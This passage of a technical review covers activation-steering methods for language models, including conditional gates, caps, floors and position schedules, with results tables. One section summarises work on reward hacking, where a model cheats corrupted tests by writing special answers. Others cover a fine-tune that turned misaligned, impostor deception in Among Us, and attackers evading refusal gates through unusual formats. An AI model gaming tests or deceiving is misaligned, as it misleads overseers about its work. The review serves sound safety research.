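| Llama, honesty | 93 | 24 | 75 | 77 | 62 |
| Llama, compassion | 81 | 25 | 78 | 75 | 71 |
| Qwen, honesty | 94 | 31 | 80 | 66 | 54 |
| Qwen, compassion | 83 | 20 | 71 | 77 | 78 |

All three methods restored much of the lost trait, and none was consistently the best, though fixed addition was clearly ahead for honesty in Qwen. These scores are for steering both the prompt and the reply. Steering only the reply raised Llama's honesty to just 38 to 42 with all three methods. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from weakening the malicious prompt before the model starts to answer.

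The methods differed more in their side effects. With compassion steering, Llama's MMLU score of 82.2 fell by about 7 points under fixed addition, about 4 under the target edit and hardly at all under the mirror edit. Fixed addition was also more sensitive to small changes in layer or strength.

Herbster and colleagues had developed the new edits on honesty and compassion, so they added a test on toxicity, with a system prompt that told the model to insult people. Fixed addition restored civil replies in Llama at a strength of 3. At that strength, however, a judge preferred the steered model's answers to ordinary requests only 6% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss. The target and mirror edits stayed between 44% and 53% at every strength tested. (The civility scores come from layer 26 and the preferences from layer 29, so they don't describe exactly the same edits.)

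The new edits also worked better in long conversations. Over ten turns with a simulated user in distress, fixed addition made Llama increasingly repetitive. The share of repeated four-word sequences within a reply rose from about 4% to 18%. It rose less with the target edit and stayed level with the mirror edit. This is probably because the model's earlier compassionate replies become part of its input. Fixed addition pushes those tokens even further towards compassion, while the other two edits leave them mostly unchanged.

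The target edit failed badly with honesty steering in Llama, where it lowered the MMLU score by about 16 points, compared with 13 for fixed addition. The classifier was trained on honest and dishonest replies, and that training doesn't determine where neutral text, such as a chemistry question, should fall. In Llama, neutral text fell around or below the boundary, so the target edit kept moving tokens that needed no correction.

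The mirror edit used the same boundary but lost only about 3 points. That makes sense if most of the neutral tokens were just below that boundary, because the mirror edit barely moves them. In Qwen, the target edit changed the MMLU score by no more than about 0.6 points under honesty steering, so the problem was the position of Llama's boundary. Anyone using a target edit can check for this problem in advance by measuring how often ordinary text triggers the edit.

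The honesty direction also worked on tests that weren't used to construct it. On MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, the target edit raised Llama's honesty score from 53.6% to 81.2%, the mirror edit raised it to 75.5%, and fixed addition raised it to 77.1%. In Qwen, fixed addition scored very slightly higher than both other edits. The improvement therefore seems to come mostly from the direction, with little added by reading the projection first.

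The researchers also fine-tuned a copy of Llama on risky financial advice, which made it misaligned on unrelated topics. The same vector partly corrected this copy. Its MASK score rose from 46.2% to 79.4% with the target edit and 74.6% with the mirror edit. On a broader test, its rate of misaligned answers fell from about 41% to 24% and 21%, respectively, so restoring honesty evidently fixed only part of what the fine-tuning had changed.

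In a text version of the game Among Us, two "impostors" have to deceive the other players. Steering the impostors towards honesty raised the other players' win rate from 49% to 95% with the target edit and to 80% with the mirror edit. Herbster and colleagues left fixed addition out of this test because it could make the impostors lose just by reducing their general ability. The target edit has the same problem, since it lowered the MMLU score by 16 points with this vector. The mirror edit's 80% is therefore better evidence that honesty caused the extra wins.

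### Addition, caps and floors on the same task

Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, compared addition, caps and floors on reward hacking, where a model earns a good score by cheating. They gave Qwen3.5-27B programming problems with deliberately corrupted tests, which it could pass only by cheating, for instance by writing special answers for the faulty tests. To check that steering hadn't damaged its programming, they also gave it the original problems. They edited one layer, at every reasoning token that the model generated:

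cap: h → h − max(0, p − τ)·v

floor: h → h + max(0, τ − p)·v

One vector is the difference in means between passages where the model decides to cheat and passages where it declines. Others were trained by optimisation, each with the edit it would later use. A third kind represents references to a written set of rules against cheating. It was used with a floor, because the aim was to add something that would otherwise be missing from the model's reasoning.

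Each row below comes from 60 runs on the corrupted problems and 60 on the originals:

| Vector | Edit | Cheated | Submitted honestly | Solved the originals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 27% | 60% | 75% |
| Difference in means | Cap at −8 | 3% | 72% | 77% |
| Difference in means | Cap at −16 | 0% | 85% | 73% |
| Difference in means | Add −4 | 2% | 88% | 70% |
| Difference in means | Add −6 | 0% | 78% | 77% |
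| Optimised | Cap at −12 | 0% | 75% | 65% |
| Optimised | Add 16 | 0% | 92% | 82% |
| References to the rules | Floor at 16.5 | 10% | 58% | 73% |
| References to the rules | Add 8 | 3% | 80% | 72% |

Caps and fixed addition both nearly eliminated cheating. Floors had a weaker effect than adding the same vector. With so few runs, the 90% confidence interval around each solve rate extends about 9 points either way, so most of the differences in the last column could be due to chance. The largest difference is between the two optimised vectors, where addition did better.

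Meek and colleagues still see three advantages in caps: they make smaller changes, affect fewer tokens, and keep the activation within known limits along v. They also noticed that projections onto the cheating direction became especially volatile shortly before the model cheated. A cap can cut off such spikes and leave the rest of the reasoning unchanged.

To compare the sizes of the edits, they measured each push against the natural spread of the activations:

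size = |p′ − p| × √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of unsteered activations, which describes how much they vary in each direction and how those variations are correlated. The same push counts as larger along a direction in which activations normally vary little. The average push size covers all tokens, counting those that a cap leaves unchanged as zero. Caps can achieve their effect with a smaller average push, but this did not visibly improve problem-solving in these tests.

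Fixed addition did the most damage overall in the honesty and compassion experiments, and its greater strength there probably explains much of the difference from this result. To overcome a malicious prompt, Herbster and colleagues added, at both the prompt and the reply, two to five times the gap between the averages for good and bad replies. The programming model cheated in only about a quarter of runs before steering, so a fairly weak addition at its reasoning tokens may have been enough. Reading the projection before editing matters most when fixed addition would have to be strong.

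A cap also doesn't correct flaws in the direction it uses. Steering away from cheating along the difference-in-means vector also steered the model towards finishing the task, because the model usually declines to cheat just before it submits its work. Some of the rise in honest submissions may therefore have occurred because the model was more ready to submit, and changing the threshold wouldn't separate the two effects.

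The thresholds didn't carry over to a different kind of text. Meek and colleagues also used 400 tasks in everyday language that invite the model to game a grading rule. The projections had a different distribution there, so the researchers chose new thresholds and strengths on 91 of the tasks and tested on the other 309. Without steering, the model cheated on 42% of those 309. With vectors optimised for this kind of task, the strongest cap reduced cheating to 18%, with 8% of answers degenerate. Fixed addition at a strength of 24 did at least as well, reducing cheating to 12% with 6% of answers degenerate.

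## What changes when steering is applied only under a condition?

A cap or a floor measures the projection p and then edits it. This works if the steered feature shows whether steering is needed, but often the feature doesn't show this. For example, if someone wants a model to refuse requests for malware, a malware request that the model is about to answer and a request for a cake recipe may both have a low projection on the refusal direction, but only the first should be steered.

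A gate can base its decision on anything in the activation:

h → h + a · g(h) · v

The gate g(h) is a number computed from the activation h. When it is 0, the activation doesn't change, and when it is 1, the edit is the same as fixed addition. A gate can be set once for a whole prompt, separately for each token, or separately for each entry in an activation. It can switch steering on or off, or vary its strength.

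### One check on the prompt

*Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) introduced CAST, a method for the refusal problem that uses two vectors. The behaviour vector v is an ordinary steering vector, here for refusal. The condition vector c represents a type of prompt, such as harmful requests.

To build the steering vector v, they combined 100 harmless instructions with 100 typical openings of a refusal or of a compliant answer, and averaged the activations over each opening. To build the condition vector c, they had a language model write 4,050 harmful prompts in 45 categories, matched each with a random harmless instruction, and averaged the activations over each whole prompt. Each vector is the first principal component of its centred activations, the direction along which they vary most.

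When a prompt arrives, CAST checks it once, at one chosen layer. It computes the cosine similarity between the activation and its own projection on c, and compares the result with a threshold θ:

steer if sim( h, (h · c)·c ) > θ

With c of length 1, and ignoring a squashing function applied to the projection, the similarity simplifies to

|h · c| / (length of h)

This is the share of the activation that lies along c, ignoring its sign. An activation that points strongly away from c therefore passes the test as easily as one that points along c. That may be one reason the test has to be "greater than θ" in some models and "less than θ" in others.

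If the prompt meets the condition, CAST adds v at a range of later layers for every token of the reply. It never repeats the check, which keeps the added computation low but means that steering stays off when a harmless-looking prompt leads to a harmful reply.

Lee and colleagues tested seven models on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. These are the refusal rates for four of them:

| Model | Harmful, no steering | Harmful, always steered | Harmful, CAST | Harmless, no steering | Harmless, always steered | Harmless, CAST |
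|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8% | 100.0% | 90.7% | 0.0% | 96.4% | 2.2% |
| Danube 3 4B | 46.2% | 77.1% | 69.8% | 0.6% | 46.0% | 1.8% |
| Zephyr 7B | 35.8% | 99.3% | 88.2% | 0.2% | 94.8% | 6.8% |
| Hermes 2 Pro 8B | 19.3% | 98.0% | 83.3% | 1.0% | 91.8% | 2.4% |

The refusal vector alone made most of these models nearly useless, but adding the gate let them answer nearly all the harmless prompts while still refusing most harmful ones.

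The test was somewhat easy, though. The harmful prompts all came from one benchmark and the harmless ones from another, both in training and in testing, so the gate may partly recognise a style of writing. A second experiment avoided this by rewriting the same instructions for different categories. "Write three adjectives that describe a day" became, for crime planning, "Write three actions for a heist". Lee and colleagues could still make a model refuse chosen categories and answer others. (Their refusal counts are also rough, because any reply containing a word such as "harmful" or "illegal" counted as a refusal.)

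"Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering" describes CAST as highly sensitive to its settings. A search picks the layer, the threshold and the direction of the comparison that together give the best F1 score on the training prompts. For harmful prompts, it chose "above 0.031 at layer 8" in the small Qwen model, "below 0.048 at layer 7" in Hermes and "above 0.558 at layer 2" in Zephyr. Useful thresholds ranged from 0 to 0.1 in Hermes and from 0.4 to 0.6 in Zephyr. Using Zephyr's threshold in Hermes while keeping the "below" comparison would probably apply steering to nearly every prompt.

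Conditions can be combined into rules, such as refusing anything about hate speech or legal advice. Reversing the comparison gives the opposite rule, such as refusing everything that isn't about health. This reversal worked better for topics far in meaning from the others, so hate speech was easier to isolate than legal opinions. When one rule added refusal for some topics while another removed it for others, the added refusals generally became less reliable.

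### Strength that varies from token to token

A reply can start harmlessly and turn toxic halfway through, which a single check on the prompt would miss. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, instead compute a gate for every token at every steered layer:

g(h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

This is a linear probe whose output lies between 0 and 1. They train it to separate sentences with the unwanted behaviour from neutral ones, and use its estimated probability directly as the fraction of steering to apply. The method, DSAS, works with any edit, since it simply blends the original activation with the edited one:

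h → (1 − g)·h + g·(edited h)

With fixed addition, this amounts to adding g·a·v.

The training sets have only 32 sentences of each kind, so the researchers first reduce the activations to their five main directions of variation to keep the probe from fitting noise. They also train on the average activation of each sentence, because the tokens that make a sentence toxic aren't labelled, but the gate then has to classify single tokens.

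The neutral sentences used to train the gate can differ from the examples of the desired behaviour. In one demonstration, the researchers steered a model away from bananas and towards refusals. A gate trained to separate banana sentences from refusals might have treated any ordinary sentence as a reason to steer, so they trained it to separate banana sentences from matched sentences on other subjects. For example, they matched a sentence giving the scientific name of the banana plant with one giving the scientific name of the cat. When given a fairy-tale opening about an old man in a forest, the model switched to programming under ungated addition. With the gate, it continued the story even at twice the steering strength.

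The main test was toxicity. For each method, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues report the lowest toxicity reached while perplexity on Wikipedia rose by at most 5% and MMLU accuracy fell by at most 3%:

| Method | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5% | 18.5% | 29.4% |
| Fixed addition | 13.7% | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| Fixed addition with DSAS | 8.6% | 3.5% | 9.8% |
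| CAST | 11.5% | 14.1% | 11.1% |

The gate helped because it mostly left ordinary text alone, which allowed stronger steering on toxic text before reaching the limits. But a gate doesn't always help. In Gemma, CAST left about three times as much toxicity as fixed addition without a gate, possibly because it missed too many of the prompts that led to toxic text.

DSAS also depends on its probe. If the probe can't distinguish the two kinds of sentence, its output stays near 0.5 and the method becomes fixed addition at half strength. For the banana test, the researchers therefore steered only at layers where the probe was more than 75% accurate.

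They also tried training the gate and the edit together, and at first the gate opened almost fully for every token. The training objective rewarded moving toxic activations towards non-toxic ones but didn't penalize steering neutral text. Adding a penalty for changes to neutral activations solved this.

### Gates on single entries of an activation

Once CAST or DSAS opens, it changes every entry in the activation. Some of those entries carry no information about toxicity, and others already have values typical of non-toxic text. Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, leave both kinds alone:

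h → h + a · g(h) · (m ⊙ k(h) ⊙ v)

Here g is the gate from CAST or DSAS, ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, and m and k(h) are masks of zeros and ones.

The first mask, m, is fixed in advance. For each entry, the researchers estimate the probability that a random toxic example has a higher value there than a random non-toxic one. A probability of 0.5 means that the entry is uninformative. They keep an entry if its probability differs from 0.5 by more than

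7 × √( (N₁ + N₂ + 1) / (12 · N₁ · N₂) )

where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of examples. With 700 of each, the cut-offs are about 0.39 and 0.61. This is a strict test of whether an entry carries any information at all, but it doesn't require much. An entry at 0.61 ranks a toxic and a non-toxic example correctly only 61% of the time.

The second mask, k(h), is recomputed for each token. It models each entry's values with one bell curve for toxic text and another for non-toxic text, and allows steering only if the current value is more likely under the toxic curve. For example, if an entry averages 1 in toxic text and −1 in non-toxic text, with a standard deviation of 1 in both, the mask would allow steering at a value of 0.4 but not at −0.3.

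With the same limits on perplexity and MMLU, DSAS lowered the share of toxic continuations in Gemma 3 4B from 6.52% to 3.52%, and adding both masks lowered it to 0.48%. The second mask alone lowered it to 1.26%, compared with 2.06% for the first, and was the better of the two in seven of eight comparisons. In Qwen3 1.7B, however, toxicity was lower with the second mask alone (1.86%) than with both (2.32%). Removing a concept, such as babies or football, was harder. Even with both masks, 49% to 61% of the original concept score remained.

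Unlike the other gates, these masks change the direction of the edit. When some entries of v are set to zero, the edit no longer lies along v, so it also changes the remainder r. Masking could remove some of what a flawed vector contains besides its intended feature, but it could equally distort a good vector, because a feature is usually spread over many entries.

*Semantics-Adaptive Activation Intervention for LLMs via Dynamic Steering Vectors* (Wang, Yang and Peng, 2025) describes an earlier method that also selects entries, but uses the same selection for every input. It picks the entries with the largest average difference between right and wrong answers and multiplies them by a fixed factor. Because this scales the input's own values, an entry on the wrong side moves further the wrong way, as token A did when its projection was doubled. In Llama 2 7B Chat, applying the method to attention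 heads raised average accuracy on seven multiple-choice tasks from 64.9% to 70.1%, compared with 68.4% for fixed addition. Applying it to whole-layer activations raised average accuracy only to 66.1% and cut the combined truthfulness and informativeness score on TruthfulQA from 66.5% to 25.4%.

### Learning the strength itself

CAST and DSAS detect a condition and assume that steering should follow. A gate can also learn directly which strength produces the desired text. Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, keep a difference-in-means vector v at each layer and learn a strength for it:

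strength = w · h + b

h → h + (w · h + b)·v

This is an affine function, meaning a weighted sum of the activation's entries plus a constant. The strength has no upper limit and can be negative.

In the politeness example, suppose the gate learned w = −0.5v and b = 6, so that the strength is 6 − 0.5p. The table compares it with fixed addition and with a gate between 0 and 1, whose values of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 are invented:

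| Token | Projection before | After adding 6 | After adding 6 × gate | Strength 6 − 0.5p | After adding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −4 | 2 | 1.4 | 8 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| C | 10 | 16 | 10.6 | 1 | 11 |

The learned strength pushes A the most and C hardly at all. It narrows the gap between them from 14 to 7 but keeps the tokens in order, whereas setting every projection to 8 would make them all equal. A real gate can depend on more than p, because w can point in any direction. For example, it could learn to push harder at the start of a reply if activations there have something in common.

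Training needs only 60 example replies per attribute, plus 20 to decide when to stop. For most behaviours a larger model wrote the examples. The gate learns to make the model predict these replies well, while everything else stays frozen:

loss = (next-token error on the replies) + λ × average of (strength − α)²

The second term, an anchor, pulls the strength towards α, the constant that worked best for that model. This prevents the gate from shutting off, which it might otherwise do because the training replies already show the attribute. After ten words of a German reply, the model can predict an eleventh German word without steering, so steering does little to reduce the next-token error. In use, the model has to write those first ten words itself. Removing the anchor lowered the average score from 86.6 to 81.9 in Llama 3.1 8B, and from 78.6 to 75.3 in Llama 3.2 3B.

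Gurgurov and colleagues tested nine models with 2 to 14 billion parameters on nine languages and 14 behaviours, such as humour, formality and refusal. Most scores are harmonic means, which are low if any part is low. A reply that scores 0.9 for language, 0.9 for humour and 0.1 for relevance gets about 0.25 overall. For one attribute at a time, the average score was 84.1 with gated steering, 74.8 with constant-strength steering and 80.3 with a prompt that asked for the attribute.

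The gates' lead over prompting comes from two behaviours that the models are trained to refuse. The gates scored 90.5 for complying with harmful requests, compared with 8.4 for prompting, and 61.0 for writing toxic text, compared with 15.4. Without these two behaviours, prompting averages 86.8 and the gates 84.8. The gates also did badly at informal style, scoring 15.4 compared with 48.1 for steering at constant strength.

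### Several gates at once

Steering toward a humorous reply in German requires two vectors, and adding both often works poorly even if each works alone. Earlier layers have already applied the German vector when the humour gate reads the activation, and the gate was not trained on such activations. If it detects humour partly from English wordplay, for example, it might keep steering strongly toward humour in German text that is already funny.

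Gurgurov and colleagues therefore train the gates together. They start from the separately trained gates, apply both edits at once, and adjust both gates to predict replies that have both attributes. This stage has no anchor. In a sequential version, the first gate stays frozen and only the second adapts. Pairing nine languages with 14 behaviours gives 126 pairs, and the average scores over all nine models were:

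| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Gates trained jointly | 82.5 |
| Second gate trained with the first frozen | 78.3 |
| Prompting | 72.4 |
| Gates trained apart | 64.8 |
| Constant strengths | 49.6 |
| Rotation in a subspace shared by the attributes | 48.2 |
| Pushes computed from a classifier's gradients | 43.2 |

Letting the strength vary with the activation added about 15 points over constant strength, and training the gates together added about 18 more. In Llama 3.1 8B, joint training reached 83.2 when it started from separately trained gates, but only 72.1 when it started from random ones.

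Constant strength might have done better under other conditions. The researchers applied the same strength at every layer, which lets the effects accumulate, and tuned it for each attribute separately. A constant tuned for each pair, or applied at one well-chosen layer, would be a stronger baseline. Prompting was also at a disadvantage, since 18 of the 126 pairs involved harmful compliance or toxicity.

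The gates also preserved much more of the models' knowledge. Average accuracy on four multiple-choice benchmarks, for the two Llama models, was 70.7% without steering:

| Attributes steered at once | Constant strength | Gates |
|---|---|---|
| One | 62.3% | 68.1% |
| Two | 41.6% | 63.9% |
| Three | 39.2% | 61.2% |

The figures for two and three attributes come from jointly trained gates. With two attributes, steering at constant strength lowered the knowledge test score by 29 points, while gated steering lowered it by about 7. The gates evidently didn't switch off completely on the test questions, even though answering them requires neither attribute.

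In Llama 3.1 8B, joint training raised the average absolute product of the two gates' strengths from 0.08 to 0.46 and lowered the share of cases in which both had the same sign from 71% to 39%. The gates applied their vectors more strongly at the same time instead of alternating, often with one adding its vector and the other subtracting.

The researchers also looked for cancellation between the two pushes, using the ratio

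|strength₁·v₁ + strength₂·v₂| / (|strength₁| + |strength₂|)

With joint training, the ratio of the combined push's length to the summed lengths of the individual pushes rose from 0.765 to 0.793, which was interpreted as less cancellation. But two equal pushes at right angles give 0.71 without any cancellation, and unequal ones give more, so the small rise could just mean that the pushes became less equal. The vectors for different attributes were nearly at right angles, so the interference probably comes more from how gates and later layers respond to the combined edit than from overlap between the vectors.

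Joint training requires a separate training run for each new combination of attributes. The runs are short, but someone who wants many combinations would have to train and check every one.

### When the condition is rare

A gate can fail to open when it should, or open when it shouldn't. The refusal rates for Hermes 2 Pro allow a rough estimate of both errors for CAST. The model refused 98.0% of harmful prompts when always steered, 19.3% when never steered and 83.3% with the gate. If the gate opened on a fraction x of them, and the prompts it missed were otherwise typical, then

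0.980x + 0.193(1 − x) = 0.833

This gives x ≈ 0.81, so the gate missed about 19% of harmful prompts. The same calculation for harmless prompts gives a false-trigger rate of about 1.5%.

These look like good numbers, and on a test set that is about half harmful they are. But most people who use a chatbot aren't asking for anything harmful. For 100,000 prompts, the same two rates give:

| Share of prompts that are harmful | Correct triggers | False triggers | Triggers that are correct |
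|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40,500 | 750 | 98% |
| 1% | 810 | 1,485 | 35% |
| 0.1% | 81 | about 1,500 | 5% |

If one prompt in a thousand is harmful, about 19 of every 20 triggers are mistakes. Conditional steering is still far better than constant steering, which would make Hermes refuse about 92% of harmless prompts. Whether 81 correct triggers justify 1,500 unnecessary refusals depends on how bad the harmful replies would be.

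The usual way of choosing a threshold hides this problem. Lee and colleagues chose the threshold that maximised F1 on training data with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. The gate in the table has an F1 of about 0.89 when half the prompts are harmful, but about 0.10 when one in a thousand is. A threshold chosen on data with a realistic share of harmful prompts would be stricter, so it would miss more of them.

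A gate that varies the steering strength continuously makes each false trigger less harmful, because a doubtful token is steered only weakly. The gate can still be poorly calibrated for rare conditions if its training data were balanced, as they were for DSAS.

The second GAPS mask likewise assumes that toxic and non-toxic text are equally common. Fereidouni and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a lower starting probability for toxic text where most contexts are benign. That correction could go too far when applied to single entries. If one context in a thousand is toxic, a value must be 999 times likelier under the toxic curve than under the non-toxic one before the context is more likely toxic than not. For the invented entry with averages of 1 and −1, only 0.7% of toxic examples would reach the required value of about 3.45. The mask would almost never allow steering, even though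 this entry is far more informative than the method requires. Combining the evidence from many entries before deciding, as a probe does, would avoid this.

### Inputs unlike the calibration data

A gate trained on toxic and neutral sentences also produces a number for a maths problem, a legal contract or a page of code, but its training doesn't determine what that number should be. The target edit for honesty had the same problem in Llama.

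Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, add a gate that reduces steering on unfamiliar prompts. It compares the activation x at the last token of the prompt with the stored examples of desired and undesired behaviour:

support = [ Σ φⱼ · K(x, undesired example j) ] × [ Σ ψᵢ · K(x, desired example i) ]

K is close to 1 for nearby activations and close to 0 for distant ones, and φ and ψ are weights fitted to the examples. Support is high only if x is near examples of both kinds.

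To interpret this number, the researchers compute it for a set of familiar prompts. Let u be the fraction of those prompts that have more support than the new one. The gate is then

g = min( 1, (1 − u) / (1 − q) )

where q is a chosen coverage level. With q = 0.7, a prompt at u = 0.5 gets full steering, one at u = 0.85 gets half, and one with less support than every familiar prompt gets none. The model computes this once per prompt and keeps the value for the whole reply. Familiar prompts also lose some steering by design, about 15% on average at this setting.

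The researchers fitted a truthfulness vector on TruthfulQA and tested Llama 3.1 8B on other tasks. With q = 0.7, the average gate value was 0.85 on TruthfulQA, 0.50 and 0.31 on two sets of factual questions, 0.07 on GSM8K and 0 on MMLU. GSM8K and MMLU may have been easy to distinguish from TruthfulQA because their prompts included worked examples, unlike the TruthfulQA prompts.

They also tested a simpler gate that can be attached to any steering method. It measures only the distance from the prompt to its 32nd-nearest undesired example. The table shows both gates, the simple one with fixed addition and both with COBRAS, the researchers' own method, which turns activations without changing their length:

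| Method | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 43.0% | 48.7% | 61.6% |
| Fixed addition | 61.0% | 15.8% | 59.8% |
| Fixed addition, distance gate | 58.6% | 48.9% | 61.6% |
| COBRAS, no gate | 68.1% | 1.3% | 48.5% |
| COBRAS, distance gate | 63.6% | 47.7% | 61.6% |
| COBRAS, support gate | 64.8% | 48.6% | 61.6% |

Without a gate, a vector meant to make answers more truthful ruined the model's arithmetic. The simple gate restored the arithmetic but lowered truthfulness by 2.4 points for fixed addition. The gate did this by barely steering on maths problems, so the result doesn't show that the vector would be harmless at a lower but still useful strength.

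The simple gate was also fragile. Its formula is

g = 1 / (1 + (distance / reference distance)^200)

With an exponent of 200, the gate value is 0.88 for a prompt 1% closer than the reference distance and 0.12 for one 1% further away. Dalili and colleagues set the reference distance at a percentile of the distances between stored examples. Moving it from the 98th percentile to the 99.5th raised COBRAS's TruthfulQA score from 65.5% to 69.2% but lowered its GSM8K accuracy from 47.5% to 11.6%.

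They trace this to a calibration mismatch, since the stored examples contain a question and an answer but the gate is applied to a prompt that has no answer yet. Even ordinary TruthfulQA prompts therefore looked unusual, with a median distance at the 96th percentile. The median for GSM8K was at the 99.2nd percentile, between the two settings. The support gate, which compares prompts with prompts, was less abrupt. Raising q from 0.6 to 0.9 lowered GSM8K accuracy from 49.7% to 43.6%.

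The best setting also depended on the model. In Mistral 7B, the 98th percentile removed nearly all the benefit on TruthfulQA, where the score was 42.7%, compared with 59.5% at the 99.5th percentile. GSM8K accuracy stayed near 36% at both settings.

Reducing steering on unfamiliar prompts makes sense for a vector that improves truthfulness, because the worst outcome is usually that the model gives its normal answer. It is riskier for a vector that makes a model refuse attacks, because an attacker could lower the gate value and switch the protection off by writing in an unusual format or a rare language. For such a vector, it may be safer to keep steering on unfamiliar prompts and accept more false triggers.

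## What changes when strength varies over the text or across layers?

A gate turns steering on or off based on the activation. A schedule sets the strength based on something simpler, such as the token's position in the text or the layer number. Position matters because the model computes each token's activations partly from those of earlier tokens, so steering at one token also affects the tokens after it.

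### How a steered token affects later ones

At each layer, a token collects information from earlier tokens through attention. Each earlier token j supplies a key, which determines its attention weight w_j, and a value x_j, which is the content it passes on. The output of an attention head is a weighted average:

output = (w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

Steering a token changes its keys and values at every later layer, and the model reuses these for the rest of the reply. Suppose steering shifts the value of each steered token by the same amount δ and leaves the weights alone. The head's output then shifts by

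δ × (share of attention that goes to steered tokens)

If someone steers only the reply, steered tokens make up a small share of the context at first and a larger share as the reply gets longer. Their influence on later tokens therefore grows even if the strength is constant, and it adds to the direct effect of steering on each new token. The words already generated also influence what follows, since a reply that begins with an apology will probably continue as a refusal.

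Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, use the same reasoning to work out how strongly one token must be steered to replace weaker steering of many:

strength on one token = strength on each of many × (attention to all of them) / (attention to the one)

If 128 tokens receive equal attention, a strength of 0.1 on each corresponds to 12.8 on a single token. This is exact only if the attention weights don't change, but in OLMo 3 7B the predicted strength gave the closest match among those tested.

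Prompting works through attention too. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) describes it as a form of steering that applies a different edit at each token. Zhu and Zhu proved that, under certain conditions, editing one existing token can give an attention head exactly the same output as adding a prompt token would. The proof holds all other activations fixed and covers a single layer, so it doesn't show that prompting and steering are equivalent.

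### Steering the prompt, the reply or both

The usable range of strengths depends heavily on which tokens get the push. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) set these maximum strengths for its experiments with difference-in-means vectors:

| Tokens steered | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and reply | 3 | 3 |
| Whole prompt | 5 | 5 |
| Reply | 50 | 80 |
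| Last prompt token | 50 | 80 |

These values are the ends of test ranges, not measured breaking points, but they suggest that steering a whole prompt destabilises a model at about a tenth of the strength needed when steering only the reply. Steering the prompt changes all the context used to generate the reply, including the question.

*Towards Steering without Sacrifice* compared steering locations by training a separate vector for each, learning its strength along with its direction. Steering the whole prompt made the concept strongest in the replies but gave the lowest overall scores, which also count fluency and relevance. Steering only the first two and last two prompt tokens gave the best overall scores in all three models.

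The difference was largest on maths. The models had to solve problems from a condensed version of GSM8K while also expressing an unrelated concept:

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 79.0% | 93.0% | 97.0% |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 61.0% | 88.6% | 93.4% |
| Steering four prompt tokens | 50.5% | 68.4% | 78.2% |
| Steering every token | 10.7% | 8.6% | 6.6% |

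Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable, because even asking for the concept lowered it. These prompts were about 1,000 tokens long. On a steering scale from 0 to 2, the four-token edit scored lower than full steering in both Gemma models (0.36 against 0.66 in the smaller one) but higher in Qwen (1.04 against 0.75). Full steering was also the most resistant to user prompts meant to suppress the concept, so someone who expects such prompts may want to keep using it.

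### Steering only the first token

Zhu and Zhu steered only the last token of the prompt, from which the model produces its first word. They used ordinary difference-in-means vectors in four Qwen3 and OLMo 3 models, with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and tested safety, sentiment, politeness and two answer formats. In one example, a model asked for drug synthesis steps began its reply with "Sorry" and went on to refuse without further steering.

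Steering one or five tokens often kept much of the effect of full steering and preserved more accuracy on general questions or maths. Steering five tokens gave more control than steering one, but somewhat lower accuracy. Full steering still had the strongest effect in some tests. The comparison may be a little unfair to full steering, because Zhu and Zhu tried only four strengths for fixed addition, each ten times the last. If a method works only in a narrow range of strengths, its best setting could easily fall between two of those tested.

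An edit at the start can affect the end of a long reply. After a single early edit, models solved a maths problem step by step and then wrote the final answer in the steered format. Zhu and Zhu couldn't tell whether the stored activations or the early words carried this effect.

Steering only the first token isn't always enough. Scalena, Sarti and Nissim (2024), in *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition*, steered Mistral 7B towards other languages, safe or unsafe answers, and formal or informal style. Steering only the first token generally did worst, except for safety and formality, which the model already showed by default. When asked in English to name two types of desert, the model steered towards Italian began with "Due", Italian for "two". It then continued as if "Due" were the English word, producing "Due to the arid climate".

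A model that starts its reply with "Sorry" will almost always go on to refuse, but one that starts with "Due" may not continue in Italian. The vectors may also matter, because Scalena and colleagues computed a separate one for each position in the reply. Their first vector may have captured how an Italian answer begins and little else about Italian.

*Towards Steering without Sacrifice* also warns that vectors made for steering every token, including differences in means, can't simply be reused to steer a few prompt tokens. The best directions for the two uses differ, and the strength has to be chosen again. Zhu and Zhu avoided much of this problem by measuring and applying their vectors at the last prompt token and by tuning the strength for each duration. The behaviours they steered were also simpler than the hundreds of concepts in AxBench.

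### Strength that fades

A schedule can also start strong and fade. Scalena and colleagues reduced the strength in a straight line over a reply of M tokens:

strength at token i = a × (1 − (i − 1) / (M − 1))

This kept the effect of constant steering with lower perplexity at the same starting strength. High strengths still damaged fluency for safety and formality.

They then used the model's own predictions to set the strength. At each token, they compared the probabilities of likely next tokens without steering and with steering at a strength of 2. The larger the difference (measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence), the higher they set the strength, up to a limit of 2. If the text so far already makes an Italian word likely, steering changes the probabilities little, so the strength drops towards zero. The strength generally fell sharply after the first few tokens, which fits the finding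 that early edits account for most of the effect. This method requires extra runs of the model for every token.

Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, used a much faster fade for SAE features:

strength at step t = a / (1 + ωt)^k

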